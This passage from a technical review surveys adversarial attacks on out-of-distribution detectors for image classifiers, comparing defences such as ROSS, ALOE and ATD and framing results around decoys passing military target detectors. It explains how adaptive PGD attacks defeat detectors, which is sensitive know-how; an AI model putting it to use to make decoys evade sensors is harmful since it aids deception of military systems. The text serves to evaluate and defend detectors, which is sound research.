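| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.2% → 99.0% | 0.986 → 0.343 |

Outlier exposure with ODIN was the best detector on unaltered images, accepting about one novel image in 24, but it accepted nearly all of them once they were perturbed. Good results on ordinary benchmarks were therefore a poor guide to performance under attack.

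Chen and colleagues altered both the familiar and the novel images, which makes these figures look worse than if they had altered only the novel ones. Lowering the scores of familiar images lowers the threshold needed to accept 95% of them, and a lower threshold lets in more novel images. In a working system, the engineer would normally set the threshold beforehand using unaltered images.

Traffic signs were easier to protect against the smallest perturbations. With outlier exposure, a detector for a 43-class sign classifier accepted 0.02% of novel images before the attack, 25.9% at a perturbation of 1/255, and 99.97% at 4/255. The plain softmax detector accepted 97.6% at 1/255. Testing only at 1/255, the smallest budget, would have made outlier exposure look fairly robust.

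### When AUROC falls below chance

A more recent study tests the outlier attack on its own. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, mainly present a defence called ROSS, but they also attacked several undefended detectors for comparison. In the tests below, they left the familiar images unchanged and used 40 PGD steps to raise the scores of novel ones. The classifiers were CIFAR-10 networks, and the results are averages over six sets of novel images. The last detector in the table, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

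| Detector | AUROC at 2/255 | AUROC at 4/255 | AUROC at 8/255 | Novel images accepted at 2/255 | Novel images accepted at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 92.6% | 99.99% |
| Energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 | 93.8% | 99.99% |
| ODIN | 0.526 | 0.259 | 0.056 | 93.2% | 99.98% |
| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 | 79.0% | 99.6% |

An AUROC below 0.5, the level of chance, means novel images usually score higher than familiar ones. At 0.038, a random familiar image scores higher than a random altered novel image in only about 1 in 26 comparisons.

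In the earlier example, familiar vehicles scored 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0 and novel ones 6.8 and 4.0, for an AUROC of 0.83. Suppose an attack adds 4 to each novel score, raising them to 10.8 and 8.0. The familiar image now scores higher in only one of the six familiar-novel pairs (9.0 against 8.0), so AUROC falls to 1/6, or 0.17.

Reversing the rule to reject high scores would make the detector reject most genuine targets and accept unaltered novel objects. Rejecting only unusually high scores would not work for long, because an attacker who knew about the upper limit could stop as soon as the score passed the lower one. The PGD attack in these tests kept raising the score for all 40 steps, well beyond what many images needed.

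AUROC can also hide a failure, because an attacker only needs to get past the one threshold in use. At 2/255, the softmax detector's AUROC of 0.578 suggests that it still separates the two groups slightly, but at the usual threshold it accepted 92.6% of the altered novel images.

Newer detectors still have this weakness. The detector from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* perturbs each image to lower its score. Combined with fDBD, it accepted 61.8% of novel images altered at 2/255, fewer than any other detector in the table, but 99.5% of those altered at 8/255.

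In a separate test, Stoica and colleagues altered only the inlier images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and AUROC fell to 0.279 for softmax and 0.208 for energy.

### Stronger models

The networks in these tests were fairly small, and models with much more training might resist attacks better. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested detectors built on large pretrained models. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the novel ones came from CIFAR-10. Telling the two sets apart is hard even without an attacker because both contain everyday objects and animals at the same resolution.

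One of the detectors used CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP can compare an image with written class names without further training on those classes. The CLIP detector had an AUROC of 0.947 on unaltered images, but an attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced this to below 0.10.

CLIP was the least robust method that Fort tested. It did even worse than the simple softmax score on a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attacked sample had only 128 images, but a fall from 0.947 to below 0.10 is far too large to be sampling error. The result comes from one way of using one model, so we can't infer a failure rate for newer vision-language detectors from it. But it shows that a detector can separate similar objects well on ordinary images and still fail after the smallest possible change.

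### When the attack ignores the detector

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it. They altered familiar images to fool the classifier, then checked whether the detectors rejected them. These are ordinary adversarial examples, so a detector accepting one is not a joint failure. The results still show how an attack aimed only at the classifier affects the detectors' scores.

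On ImageNet, PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255 fooled a standard network on 99.97% of the images. When the detectors were tested on telling altered images from unaltered ones, AUROC was 0.041 for the softmax detector and 0.001 for the energy detector, so they almost always scored the altered images as more familiar than the unaltered ones. The attack targeted only the classifier, but it made the network so confident in the wrong class that it fooled the detectors too.

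DeepFool, a different attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. On CIFAR-10, the softmax detector accepted 39.8% of the DeepFool images, compared with 99.3% of the PGD images. DeepFool tends to stop just after crossing the boundary between two classes, where their probabilities are nearly equal and confidence is low. PGD uses the rest of the perturbation budget to move the image further into the wrong class. A detector that catches many minimal perturbations may therefore miss nearly all the images from an attacker who uses slightly larger ones.

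Only two of the 16 detectors, both based on Mahalanobis distance, could partly detect the altered images. The success of one of them depended heavily on the attack. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.9995 against PGD but close to chance against the fast gradient sign method (0.529) and DeepFool (0.492).

One possible reason for the near-perfect result is that PGD overshot the average for the wrong class, which a combined objective would discourage. When Chen and colleagues attacked a Mahalanobis score directly, the detector accepted about 90% of the novel images at a quarter of that budget. The results are not directly comparable because the two experiments used different networks and images, and Chen and colleagues altered both groups. Even so, Lorenz and colleagues' high score is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who knows which detector is in use.

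### From image benchmarks to sensors

Nearly all of these attacks assumed white-box access, but Sehwag and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes succeed with less access. They altered 30 images of digits, clothing and noise that a commercial content-moderation service had labelled "safe". Using only the class probabilities that the service returned, they made it misclassify every image into each of its four other categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs". The attacks took 3,000 queries on average and reached a mean confidence of 0.7. Against a military system, that many queries would probably be practical only on a captured or purchased copy.

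A bigger gap is that none of these experiments tested a detector for radar, infrared or overhead images. They used ordinary photographs, handwritten digits, traffic signs, textures and noise, often only 32 pixels across. The mechanism does not depend on the subject of the picture, so a neural network for radar images could have the same weakness if an opponent can alter its stored data. But the failure rates do not apply to radar, because radar values depend on how the software scales and filters the returned signal, so a change of 8/255 is not equivalent to the same change in a photograph.

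## What a test must include before a detector counts as robust

A detector is robust within a perturbation budget if no input change of that size or smaller makes it decide wrongly. One successful attack disproves robustness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence for it because a better attack might have worked. Researchers must therefore show that they searched hard for a successful attack. A valid test attacks the whole system, tries both to get outliers accepted and to get normal inputs rejected, and adapts the attack to the defence. It also needs informative gradients and a realistic perturbation budget. Much of the evidence for these requirements comes from work on tampering detectors, which look for altered images of familiar objects rather than for novel objects.

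### Attacking the whole system

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten tampering detectors from seven papers. Three of the detectors used a neural network trained to recognise altered images. On handwritten digits, two of those three caught at least 98% of the alterations aimed only at the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together in these two systems. They treated each system as one classifier with an extra class, "rejected", and searched for a small change that would make the system assign the image a chosen digit label. The attack succeeded every time against both systems. On average, the changes were only 10% to 13% larger than those that fooled the unprotected classifier.

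The attack used in the test must also account for anything the system does to an image before classifying it. One defence blurred each image slightly, which undid 80% of the weaker alterations. When Carlini and Wagner included the blur in their attack, they could fool the system with alterations no larger than before.

To measure joint failures, a test must also record which label the classifier gives each accepted image, and with what confidence.

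### Both directions

A defence against inlier attacks may do little against outlier attacks. PRO, the detector from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shifts each image to lower its score before scoring it. Stoica and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, using fDBD as the underlying score:

| Detector | AUROC, familiar images altered | AUROC, novel images altered |
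|---|---|---|
| fDBD alone | 0.355 | 0.179 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.541 | 0.196 |

A tester who altered only the familiar images would have reported a large improvement from PRO. PRO made almost no difference against the outlier attack, which matters for joint failure. Stoica and colleagues attribute this to the direction of PRO's own shift, which lowers the score and so helps only against attacks that also lower it.

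### An attacker who knows the defence

One of the ten tampering detectors used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It ran each image through the network many times and rejected it if the outputs varied too much. The detector caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images when the attack didn't take the detector into account.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the full system left the detector still catching 60% of the altered images, which could have made the system look fairly robust. They found that their objective mixed quantities of very different sizes, so the search made little progress. They then drew several fixed versions of the randomised network and looked for one change that fooled them all. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

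On CIFAR-10, the successful changes were about five times larger than those that fooled an unprotected network, but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner therefore considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. Even so, the case shows that an adaptive attack can be weak.

Keeping the trained network secret gave limited protection. On digits, attacks computed on a separately trained copy worked against the original 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 15% larger.

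### Gradients that help the attack

Some defences remove or scramble the gradient that PGD follows, but perturbations that would fool the system still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect.

Suppose a detector rounds its score to the nearest whole number and accepts the image if the result is 6 or above. A tractor scores 5.4, which rounds to 5. A tiny change to the image leaves the rounded score at 5, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. An attacker who knows about the rounding can run PGD on the unrounded score instead. Raising it to 5.6 gets the tractor accepted, because 5.6 rounds to 6.

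*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways a defence can disrupt the gradients used to attack it. A step such as rounding can leave no usable gradient. Randomness can change the gradient each time it is computed. Running a network repeatedly on its own output can make the gradient shrink towards zero or become enormous.

One warning sign of a weak test, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attacks without access to the network succeed where white-box attacks fail. A white-box attacker could have used the same perturbations, so the white-box search must have been poor. Another sign is that an attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation, as happened with Sehwag and colleagues' calibrated classifier.

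Researchers often check a defence against a list of five signs of obfuscated gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this test is not conclusive. They are particularly concerned about defences that add random noise, because these often appear robust due to obfuscated gradients.

### A realistic budget

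If the budget is too small, a fragile detector can look robust, as outlier exposure did on traffic signs at 1/255.

A budget can also be so large that no detector could pass a proper test. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) presented a detector for both altered and novel inputs, along with an attack designed for it. On handwritten digits, the detector missed at most 5% of the altered images while rejecting up to 20% of ordinary ones. The budget allowed changes with a Euclidean size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of up to 8.9, enough to turn about 79 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white.

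Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that this distance is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace one digit with another, and the detector should accept the replacement because it is also a genuine digit. The good result therefore shows that the attack was too weak, even though Raghuram and colleagues designed it with their defence in mind.

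For a military sensor, the budget should reflect what an opponent could really change, either in the stored data or in the scene.

### Why a large claim deserves suspicion

Tramèr also offers a way to judge a claim without running a new attack. The argument applies to a classifier that can reject inputs, such as a target classifier with a tampering detector, and has six steps:

1. Suppose the system is robust at distance ε. It labels the original image correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.
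2. Build a new classifier that never rejects. If the original system accepts an image, the new classifier copies its label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the one it received and copies the label of any that the system accepts.
3. Now suppose an attacker alters an image by at most ε/2. The search is certain to find an accepted image, because the original is within range.
4. Every image in the search is within ε/2 of the altered image, which is itself within ε/2 of the original. All of them are therefore within ε of the original, so the system gives the correct label to any that it accepts. The new classifier is robust at ε/2.
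5. The new classifier needs no extra training data. It does need an enormous amount of computation, because nobody knows a practical way to search all those images.
6. Extra computation alone is not known to make classifiers much more robust. The evidence suggests that they are held back mainly by a lack of training data.

For example, suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and an attacker changes a picture of a tank by 4. If the system rejects the altered picture, the new classifier searches all pictures within 4 levels of it. The original picture is in that range, and the system labels every picture it accepts there "tank".

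The first five steps are a proof, but the sixth is a judgement, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open. The argument shows that a large gain in detection implies an equally large gain in classification. Researchers would normally be suspicious of such a gain in classification, but their suspicion does not prove that the detection claim is false.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published defences, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best at the time. One was Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, used as a tampering detector. Its CIFAR-10 results implied at least 81% accuracy under attack at 20/255. That in turn implied a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, when the best available reached 59%. Most of the 14 defences had not been tested against an adaptive attack, and researchers later broke many of them.

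Proven results fit the argument better. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of 4/255, and a system with a reject option had 37% for perturbations of 8/255. The argument does not cover printed patches, because the usual measure of patch size does not add up in the way step 4 requires.

### Whether the argument covers novel objects

Tramèr's definition of robustness covers only altered versions of familiar images. A system could satisfy it and still accept every altered image of an unfamiliar object, such as a tractor, so the theorem does not directly apply to outlier attacks.

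Deciding whether an object is familiar or novel is a two-class classification. The detector must reject a novel tractor but accept a familiar tank, so it has no safe third option. If it withstands both outlier and inlier attacks at 8/255, it is already a robust two-class classifier at 8/255. Using it as one doesn't require halving the perturbation budget or running an impractical search.

Suppose instead that the detector withstands only outlier attacks. It accepts unaltered tanks and rejects tractors altered by up to 8 levels, but it may also reject altered tanks. Tramèr did not analyse this case, but the same construction works. The new detector accepts an image if the old one accepts any image within 4 levels of it. It accepts a tank altered by up to 4 levels because the original tank is within that range. It rejects a tractor altered by up to 4 levels because every image in range is within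 8 levels of the original tractor, and the old detector rejects all of those. The new detector therefore withstands both attacks for alterations of up to 4 levels, half the original limit.

The same suspicion applies to out-of-distribution detection, but the numbers are harder to compare. Telling house numbers from animals may be much easier than telling ten classes apart, while telling tanks from similar-looking tractors may be harder.

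### The ROSS defence

Stoica and colleagues' own defence, ROSS, works with an existing detector and doesn't require retraining the network. It makes 25 copies of each image, adds different random noise to each copy and scores them with that detector. It then takes the median score, $S_{\text{med}}$, so a few extreme values have little effect.

ROSS also measures how much the scores vary, using the median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance between the scores and their median. For five copies that score 7.0, 7.3, 7.5, 7.6 and 8.2, the median is 7.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so the median absolute deviation is 0.2.

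Stoica and colleagues expected scores to vary less for familiar images than for novel ones, so ROSS gives stable images a bonus:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_b}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

Here $S_{95}$ is the level that 95% of familiar images exceed, and $\lambda_b$, normally 0.05, sets the size of the bonus. An image gets the bonus only if its median is above $S_{95}$. Otherwise, some novel images with steady but low scores would benefit.

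With $S_{95}$ at 6, the image above scores 6 + 1.5 × 1.25, or 7.88. A tractor with a median of 6.5 and a deviation of 1.4 scores 6.52. The bonus widens the gap between them from 1.0 to 1.36, but both still score above 6.

The bonus can never move an image across $S_{95}$, so it has no effect on decisions if the threshold is exactly $S_{95}$. With fDBD as the base score, the median alone accepted 40.1% of unaltered novel CIFAR-10 test images, and the full ROSS score accepted 40.3%. With GEN as the base score, the bonus reduced the share accepted from 53.8% to 45.8%. Under the formula, such a difference is possible only if the threshold in the test was above $S_{95}$.

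Familiar images were also not always more stable. When Stoica and colleagues ranked images by stability alone, using GEN, AUROC was 0.705 on CIFAR-10 but 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet, so familiar images were usually less stable on the last two datasets.

ROSS did much better under attack than no defence. On novel images altered by up to 8/255, the best variant, which uses fDBD, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.179 to 0.588. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it accepted 82.0% of the altered novel ones. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.110 to 0.447, still below chance.

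Adding noise also makes unaltered images harder to tell apart. The table shows this for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255:

| Noise (standard deviation) | AUROC, no attack | Novel images accepted, no attack | AUROC, novel images altered | Altered novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 32.2% | 0.189 | 95.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 36.1% | 0.439 | 85.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 45.8% | 0.543 | 88.1% |
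| 0.25 | 0.588 | 82.1% | 0.505 | 83.9% |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. At that level, the detector let through about 14 more of every 100 unaltered novel objects than at the lowest noise level, although they describe the loss in performance on unaltered images as minimal. Raising the noise to 0.25 made the detector almost useless even without an attacker.

### How hard the ROSS test searched

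The main attack on ROSS raised the base detector's score without accounting for the noisy copies, the median or the bonus. Stoica and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the base score gives the attacker the most precise gradient, while averaging over random noise gives only a rough estimate. They cite earlier work that found such averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger, with a standard deviation of at least 0.5. They also argue that ROSS does not obfuscate gradients.

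The ROSS evaluation did include an adaptive attack that targeted ROSS itself, averaging over 5 noise samples with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the main attack, leaving AUROC about 3 percentage points higher and the share of novel images accepted about 7 points lower. Attacks without access to the network did not reliably lower ROSS's performance at budgets up to 8/255. This counts slightly in ROSS's favour, because if those attacks had succeeded, it would have been a sign of obfuscated gradients.

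An attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the base-score attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. The weak adaptive result is therefore not evidence of robustness, as the search probably failed to find the best attack. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), attackers need enough samples for an accurate estimate, and tests of randomised defences typically average over 10 to 30. Stoica and colleagues used fewer and gave no adaptive result at 8/255.

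The median is also difficult to attack because its gradient comes only from the copy with the middle score. An attack on the average score would use all the copies. Changing the objective can turn a failed attack into a successful one, as happened with the dropout detector. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls randomised defences notoriously difficult to evaluate.

The 82.0% acceptance rate is a minimum for the images in the test, since a stronger attack could only raise it. The test did not record labels, so the share of images that fooled both the detector and the classifier is unknown. All the attacks used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, not infrared or radar images.

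### When an adaptive attack changes the result

Decision consistency is another defence that checks whether an output stays stable when the input changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a version that slightly alters each image in six ways, including rotating, brightening and blurring it. Half of its score is the share of changes that leave the label the same. The other half is higher when the top probability changes less.

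The first attack altered familiar CIFAR-10 images without targeting the detector. The detector's AUROC for telling altered images from unaltered ones was 0.83 at a perturbation size of 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. The softmax score did far worse, at 0.37, 0.11 and 0.02, because the attack had made the network confident in the wrong class.

The adaptive attack looked for a wrong label that would also remain stable under the six changes. A weight set how much stability counted, and a weight of zero gave the ordinary attack. These tests used four of the original 14 networks:

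| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a weight of 5, the detector almost always rated altered images as more consistent than unaltered ones. More than 90% of these attacks did not change the label, so accepting those images did little harm. A weight of 1 may be more dangerous, because most attacks then produced a wrong label and detection was only moderately better than chance. AUROC alone cannot show which weight is more dangerous, because it does not measure whether an attack changed the label.

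Kalita and Singh found that this attack could rarely achieve both aims at once. They did not try stronger objectives, and they do not claim robustness. They also tested novel images but did not attack them, which leaves out the case that matters most here. An attacker might find it easier to give a stable false label to a novel object than to a familiar image. A familiar image usually starts with a stable, correct label that the attacker must overcome, while a novel object has no correct label among the trained classes.

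### A checklist for robustness claims

A reader can check a published claim with a few questions:

- **Outcome:** How many altered novel objects pass the detector and receive a confident label, at the threshold the system would use?
- **Direction:** Are there separate results for altered novel images and altered familiar ones?
- **Attack:** Did it include every step of the defence, and did the researchers try several objectives? If the adaptive attack did worse than a simple one, they should have improved it.
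- **Search:** Did success rise with the budget, and approach 100% once the limit was removed?
- **Budget:** Could an opponent make changes of this size, and would the object still be what it was before?
- **Cost:** How many genuine targets does the detector reject, and how many unaltered novel objects does it accept?
- **Data:** Does the result hold on more than one dataset, including images from the sensor in question? The most effective of Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors on digits was useless on CIFAR-10.
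- **Independence:** Has anyone other than the inventors attacked it? Seven of those ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them first.

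## Detectors trained on adversarial examples

ROSS leaves the network unchanged. Retraining the network on altered images takes more work but can remove some of its weakness. Sehwag and colleagues did this with their background class, and several teams have since built OOD detectors on the same principle. These detectors resist perturbations much better than undefended ones. The improvement depends on the perturbation budget, the novel images used in training and which images the tester alters.

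### The training objective

Ordinary adversarial training uses only familiar images, so the network never sees a perturbed novel one. Chen and colleagues added them in a method called ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). Besides the labelled familiar images, ALOE needs a collection of sample outliers, which stand in for the novel objects that the system will meet later. PGD alters every training image to be as damaging as possible within the budget, and the network then adjusts its weights $\theta$ to lower the resulting loss:

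$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{familiar}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big] \;+\; w\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{outliers}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. It is small when the network still gives a high probability to the correct label $y$ after the worst perturbation PGD finds. The second term is small when the network gives all $K$ classes nearly the same probability on a perturbed outlier. Chen and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.5.

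With three classes, the loss on an outlier is 1.10 if the probabilities are equal and 3.08 if they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the top probability is 0.8 or more, the loss is at least 1.61. So if the worst-case loss on an altered tractor stays below 1.61, no perturbation within the budget can raise its top probability to 0.8. A softmax detector with that threshold would reject the tractor, and the classifier would have low confidence in any label, so the second term counters both parts of a joint failure.

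This protection is incomplete because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and because the training lowers the loss on the sample outliers, which may not look much like the object an attacker chooses.

### ALOE and its contemporaries

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues took their sample outliers from a very large collection of tiny web images, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. They compared ALOE with two simpler versions, one without outliers and one with unaltered outliers. They trained the networks with perturbations of up to 1/255 and tested them against attacks with the same limit on both familiar and novel images.

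| Training | Novel images accepted, before → after attack | AUROC, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altered familiar images only | 67.0% → 98.4% | 0.872 → 0.667 |
| Altered familiar images, unaltered outliers | 10.5% → 88.9% | 0.978 → 0.784 |
| ALOE (both altered) | 5.5% → 54.0% | 0.983 → 0.913 |
| ALOE with ODIN scoring | 4.5% → 41.6% | 0.986 → 0.927 |

Training on outliers accounts for most of the improvement on unaltered images, and altering those outliers during training accounts for much of the improvement under attack. This agrees with Lyons Keenan and colleagues' example of points on a plane.

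ALOE still accepted more than half of the novel images at 1/255 and 82.5% at 4/255. It did far better on traffic signs, where it accepted 0.7% at 1/255 and 16.1% at 4/255. Signs have standard shapes and colours, and the novel images in that test were animals, vehicles, textures and scenes, so the two groups were already easy to tell apart.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) describes two other methods from the same period as ALOE, called RATIO and OSAD. RATIO uses ALOE's objective but limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. OSAD uses no outliers. It adds layers that remove noise and trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from its altered version, in the hope that the network will learn more about what the image shows.

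The third is ATOM, from the same five researchers as ALOE. It searches a large collection for the outliers that the network currently scores as most familiar, then trains the network on perturbed versions of them. Training on outliers that the network already rejects easily improves it little. ATOM is designed only to resist outlier attacks and does not protect familiar images.

### The re-test at 8/255

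Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that earlier evaluations had overstated how well these defences worked, because the attacks were too small or aimed at the wrong component. They retrained ALOE, OSAD and others with a budget of 8/255 to prepare the networks as well as possible for attacks of that size, then ran PGD directly on each detector's score. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the novel images from eight other datasets.

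The table gives AUROC for selected methods, each with one of the scores the researchers tried. OpenMax replaces the softmax with a layer that recalibrates the logits using a statistical model of each class. HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on clean images. The last row is ATD, the researchers' own method.

| Method and score | No attack | Familiar images altered | Novel images altered | Both altered |
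|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training, OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.208 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing under attack. This is true when the attacker alters both familiar and novel images, but several defences stay slightly above chance when the attacker alters only the novel ones. ALOE, for example, had an AUROC of 0.538 in that setting, so it could barely tell an altered novel image from an unaltered familiar one.

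On CIFAR-10, HAT was the best of the earlier defences when the attack altered novel images or both novel and familiar ones, even though HAT is a method for protecting classifiers and was trained without novel images. ALOE did better than HAT when the attack altered only familiar images, scoring 0.664 against 0.613. At this budget, training on outliers gave ALOE no advantage over HAT against attacks that altered outliers.

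The comparison was fair to the older methods in the number of attack steps, because they faced 10 and ATD faced 100. Its fairness to ALOE is otherwise harder to judge, because ALOE's AUROC on unaltered images was 0.983 in Chen and colleagues' own test but only 0.843 here. The larger training budget probably explains part of the drop. The two teams also used different test images and network designs, and competitors seldom tune a method as carefully as its developers do.

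The case against OSAD's original evaluation is clearer, because that evaluation tested the detector on images altered to fool the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated this attack on in-distribution images, the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.827 to 0.813. When they attacked the detector itself, its AUROC fell to 0.544.

### How ATD works

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) separates detection from classification. The classifier is a network already trained with HAT. ATD removes the classifier's last layer and passes the resulting features to a much smaller network, the discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an image is familiar.

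The discriminator learns from three kinds of example: altered familiar images, altered photographs of food that serve as sample outliers, and artificial outliers from a third network, the generator $G$. The generator turns random numbers $z$ into feature lists and learns to produce ones that the discriminator mistakes for familiar. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}} \log \min_{\delta} D(\phi(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}} \log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(\phi(x+\delta))\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z} \log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

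As before, $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $\delta$ stays within the budget. The weight $\alpha$, set to 0.5, balances the real and generated outliers in the discriminator's training. PGD perturbs the real images but not the generated features, because the generator is already trained to make those as deceptive as possible.

Generating features is easier than generating whole images, so the generator can cover a wider range of possible outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tried a version that generated images and did not use the HAT features. When novel images were altered, its AUROC was 0.771 at best, compared with 0.862 for ATD.

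The robust features matter most. Replacing them with features from an ordinary network reduced AUROC under the same attack to 0.147, while AUROC was still 0.720 when the robust features were kept but the discriminator was trained without perturbations. An attacker who can change an image's features at will can evade almost any detector that uses them.

ATD held up in further tests by its inventors. Increasing the number of PGD steps beyond 50 made no visible difference. AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, lowered AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688 when both groups were altered. Perturbations computed on other networks did much less damage than direct attacks, as one would expect if the gradients are informative.

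### Which attack matters for decoys

Every method in the re-test table does worst when the attack alters both groups, because the attack can then push their scores in opposite directions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues included this test to show how far the scores can move, but they consider attacks on one group at a time more realistic.

If an opponent wants a decoy, such as a tractor or a dummy, to pass as a tank, the relevant figure is the one with only novel images altered, because the real tanks that the detector compares the decoy with are unaltered. The two-sided figure becomes relevant if the opponent also disguises real tanks so that the detector rejects them.

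The choice of which images to alter can change how detectors compare. On CIFAR-100, with both familiar and novel images altered, ATD's AUROC was 0.553 and ATOM's was 0.085. With only novel images altered, the two were almost equal, at 0.739 and 0.728. On CIFAR-10, ATD was far ahead by either measure.

Even the right AUROC does not determine how many altered novel images the detector would accept. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, as is usual, an AUROC of 0.862 is compatible with accepting anywhere from 9% to 100% of the altered novel images. The figure is 9% if the accepted novel images score higher than every familiar image and the rejected ones score higher than every rejected familiar image. It is 100% if every novel image scores just above the lowest-scoring familiar images but below most of the others.

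Azizmalayeri and colleagues report only AUROC, not the share of novel images accepted under attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work on two-sided attacks for the same omission. ALOE's results suggest that this share could be high. In Chen and colleagues' test at 1/255, ALOE accepted 54% of the novel images under attack, even though its AUROC was 0.913.

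That paper also proposes a defence that adds two things to adversarial training. It shapes how images are arranged in the network's feature space, and it smooths the loss landscape, the surface that describes how the network's error changes. Where that surface is steep, a small change can greatly increase the error. Like Chen and colleagues, the paper counts rejecting an altered familiar image as an error, so a detector cannot score well simply by rejecting anything that looks tampered with.

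### Making outliers to order

ALOE and ATD both depend on a fixed collection of sample outliers. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, generate outliers that suit the familiar images instead. The process has five steps:

1. A language tool finds words close in meaning to the name of each familiar class. For "screw", it might suggest "nail". The method drops words that are too similar and adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw".
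2. An image generator adds noise to a real picture of a screw, enough to blur its details but not to erase it.
3. The generator then removes the noise step by step. At each step, CLIP compares the picture with the new phrase and steers the generator towards it.
4. CLIP checks the result and discards any picture that still looks like a screw.
5. A classifier trains on perturbed versions of the real and generated images, with all the generated ones in a single extra class.

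The resulting pictures share the background, lighting and style of the familiar images but show something else. The extra class works like Sehwag and colleagues' background class, and the detector's score is the negative of that class's logit.

Mirzaei and colleagues used a much longer attack than earlier tests, with 1,000 PGD steps from 10 random starting points, and altered both groups at 8/255. The table gives AUROC averaged over several sources of novel images:

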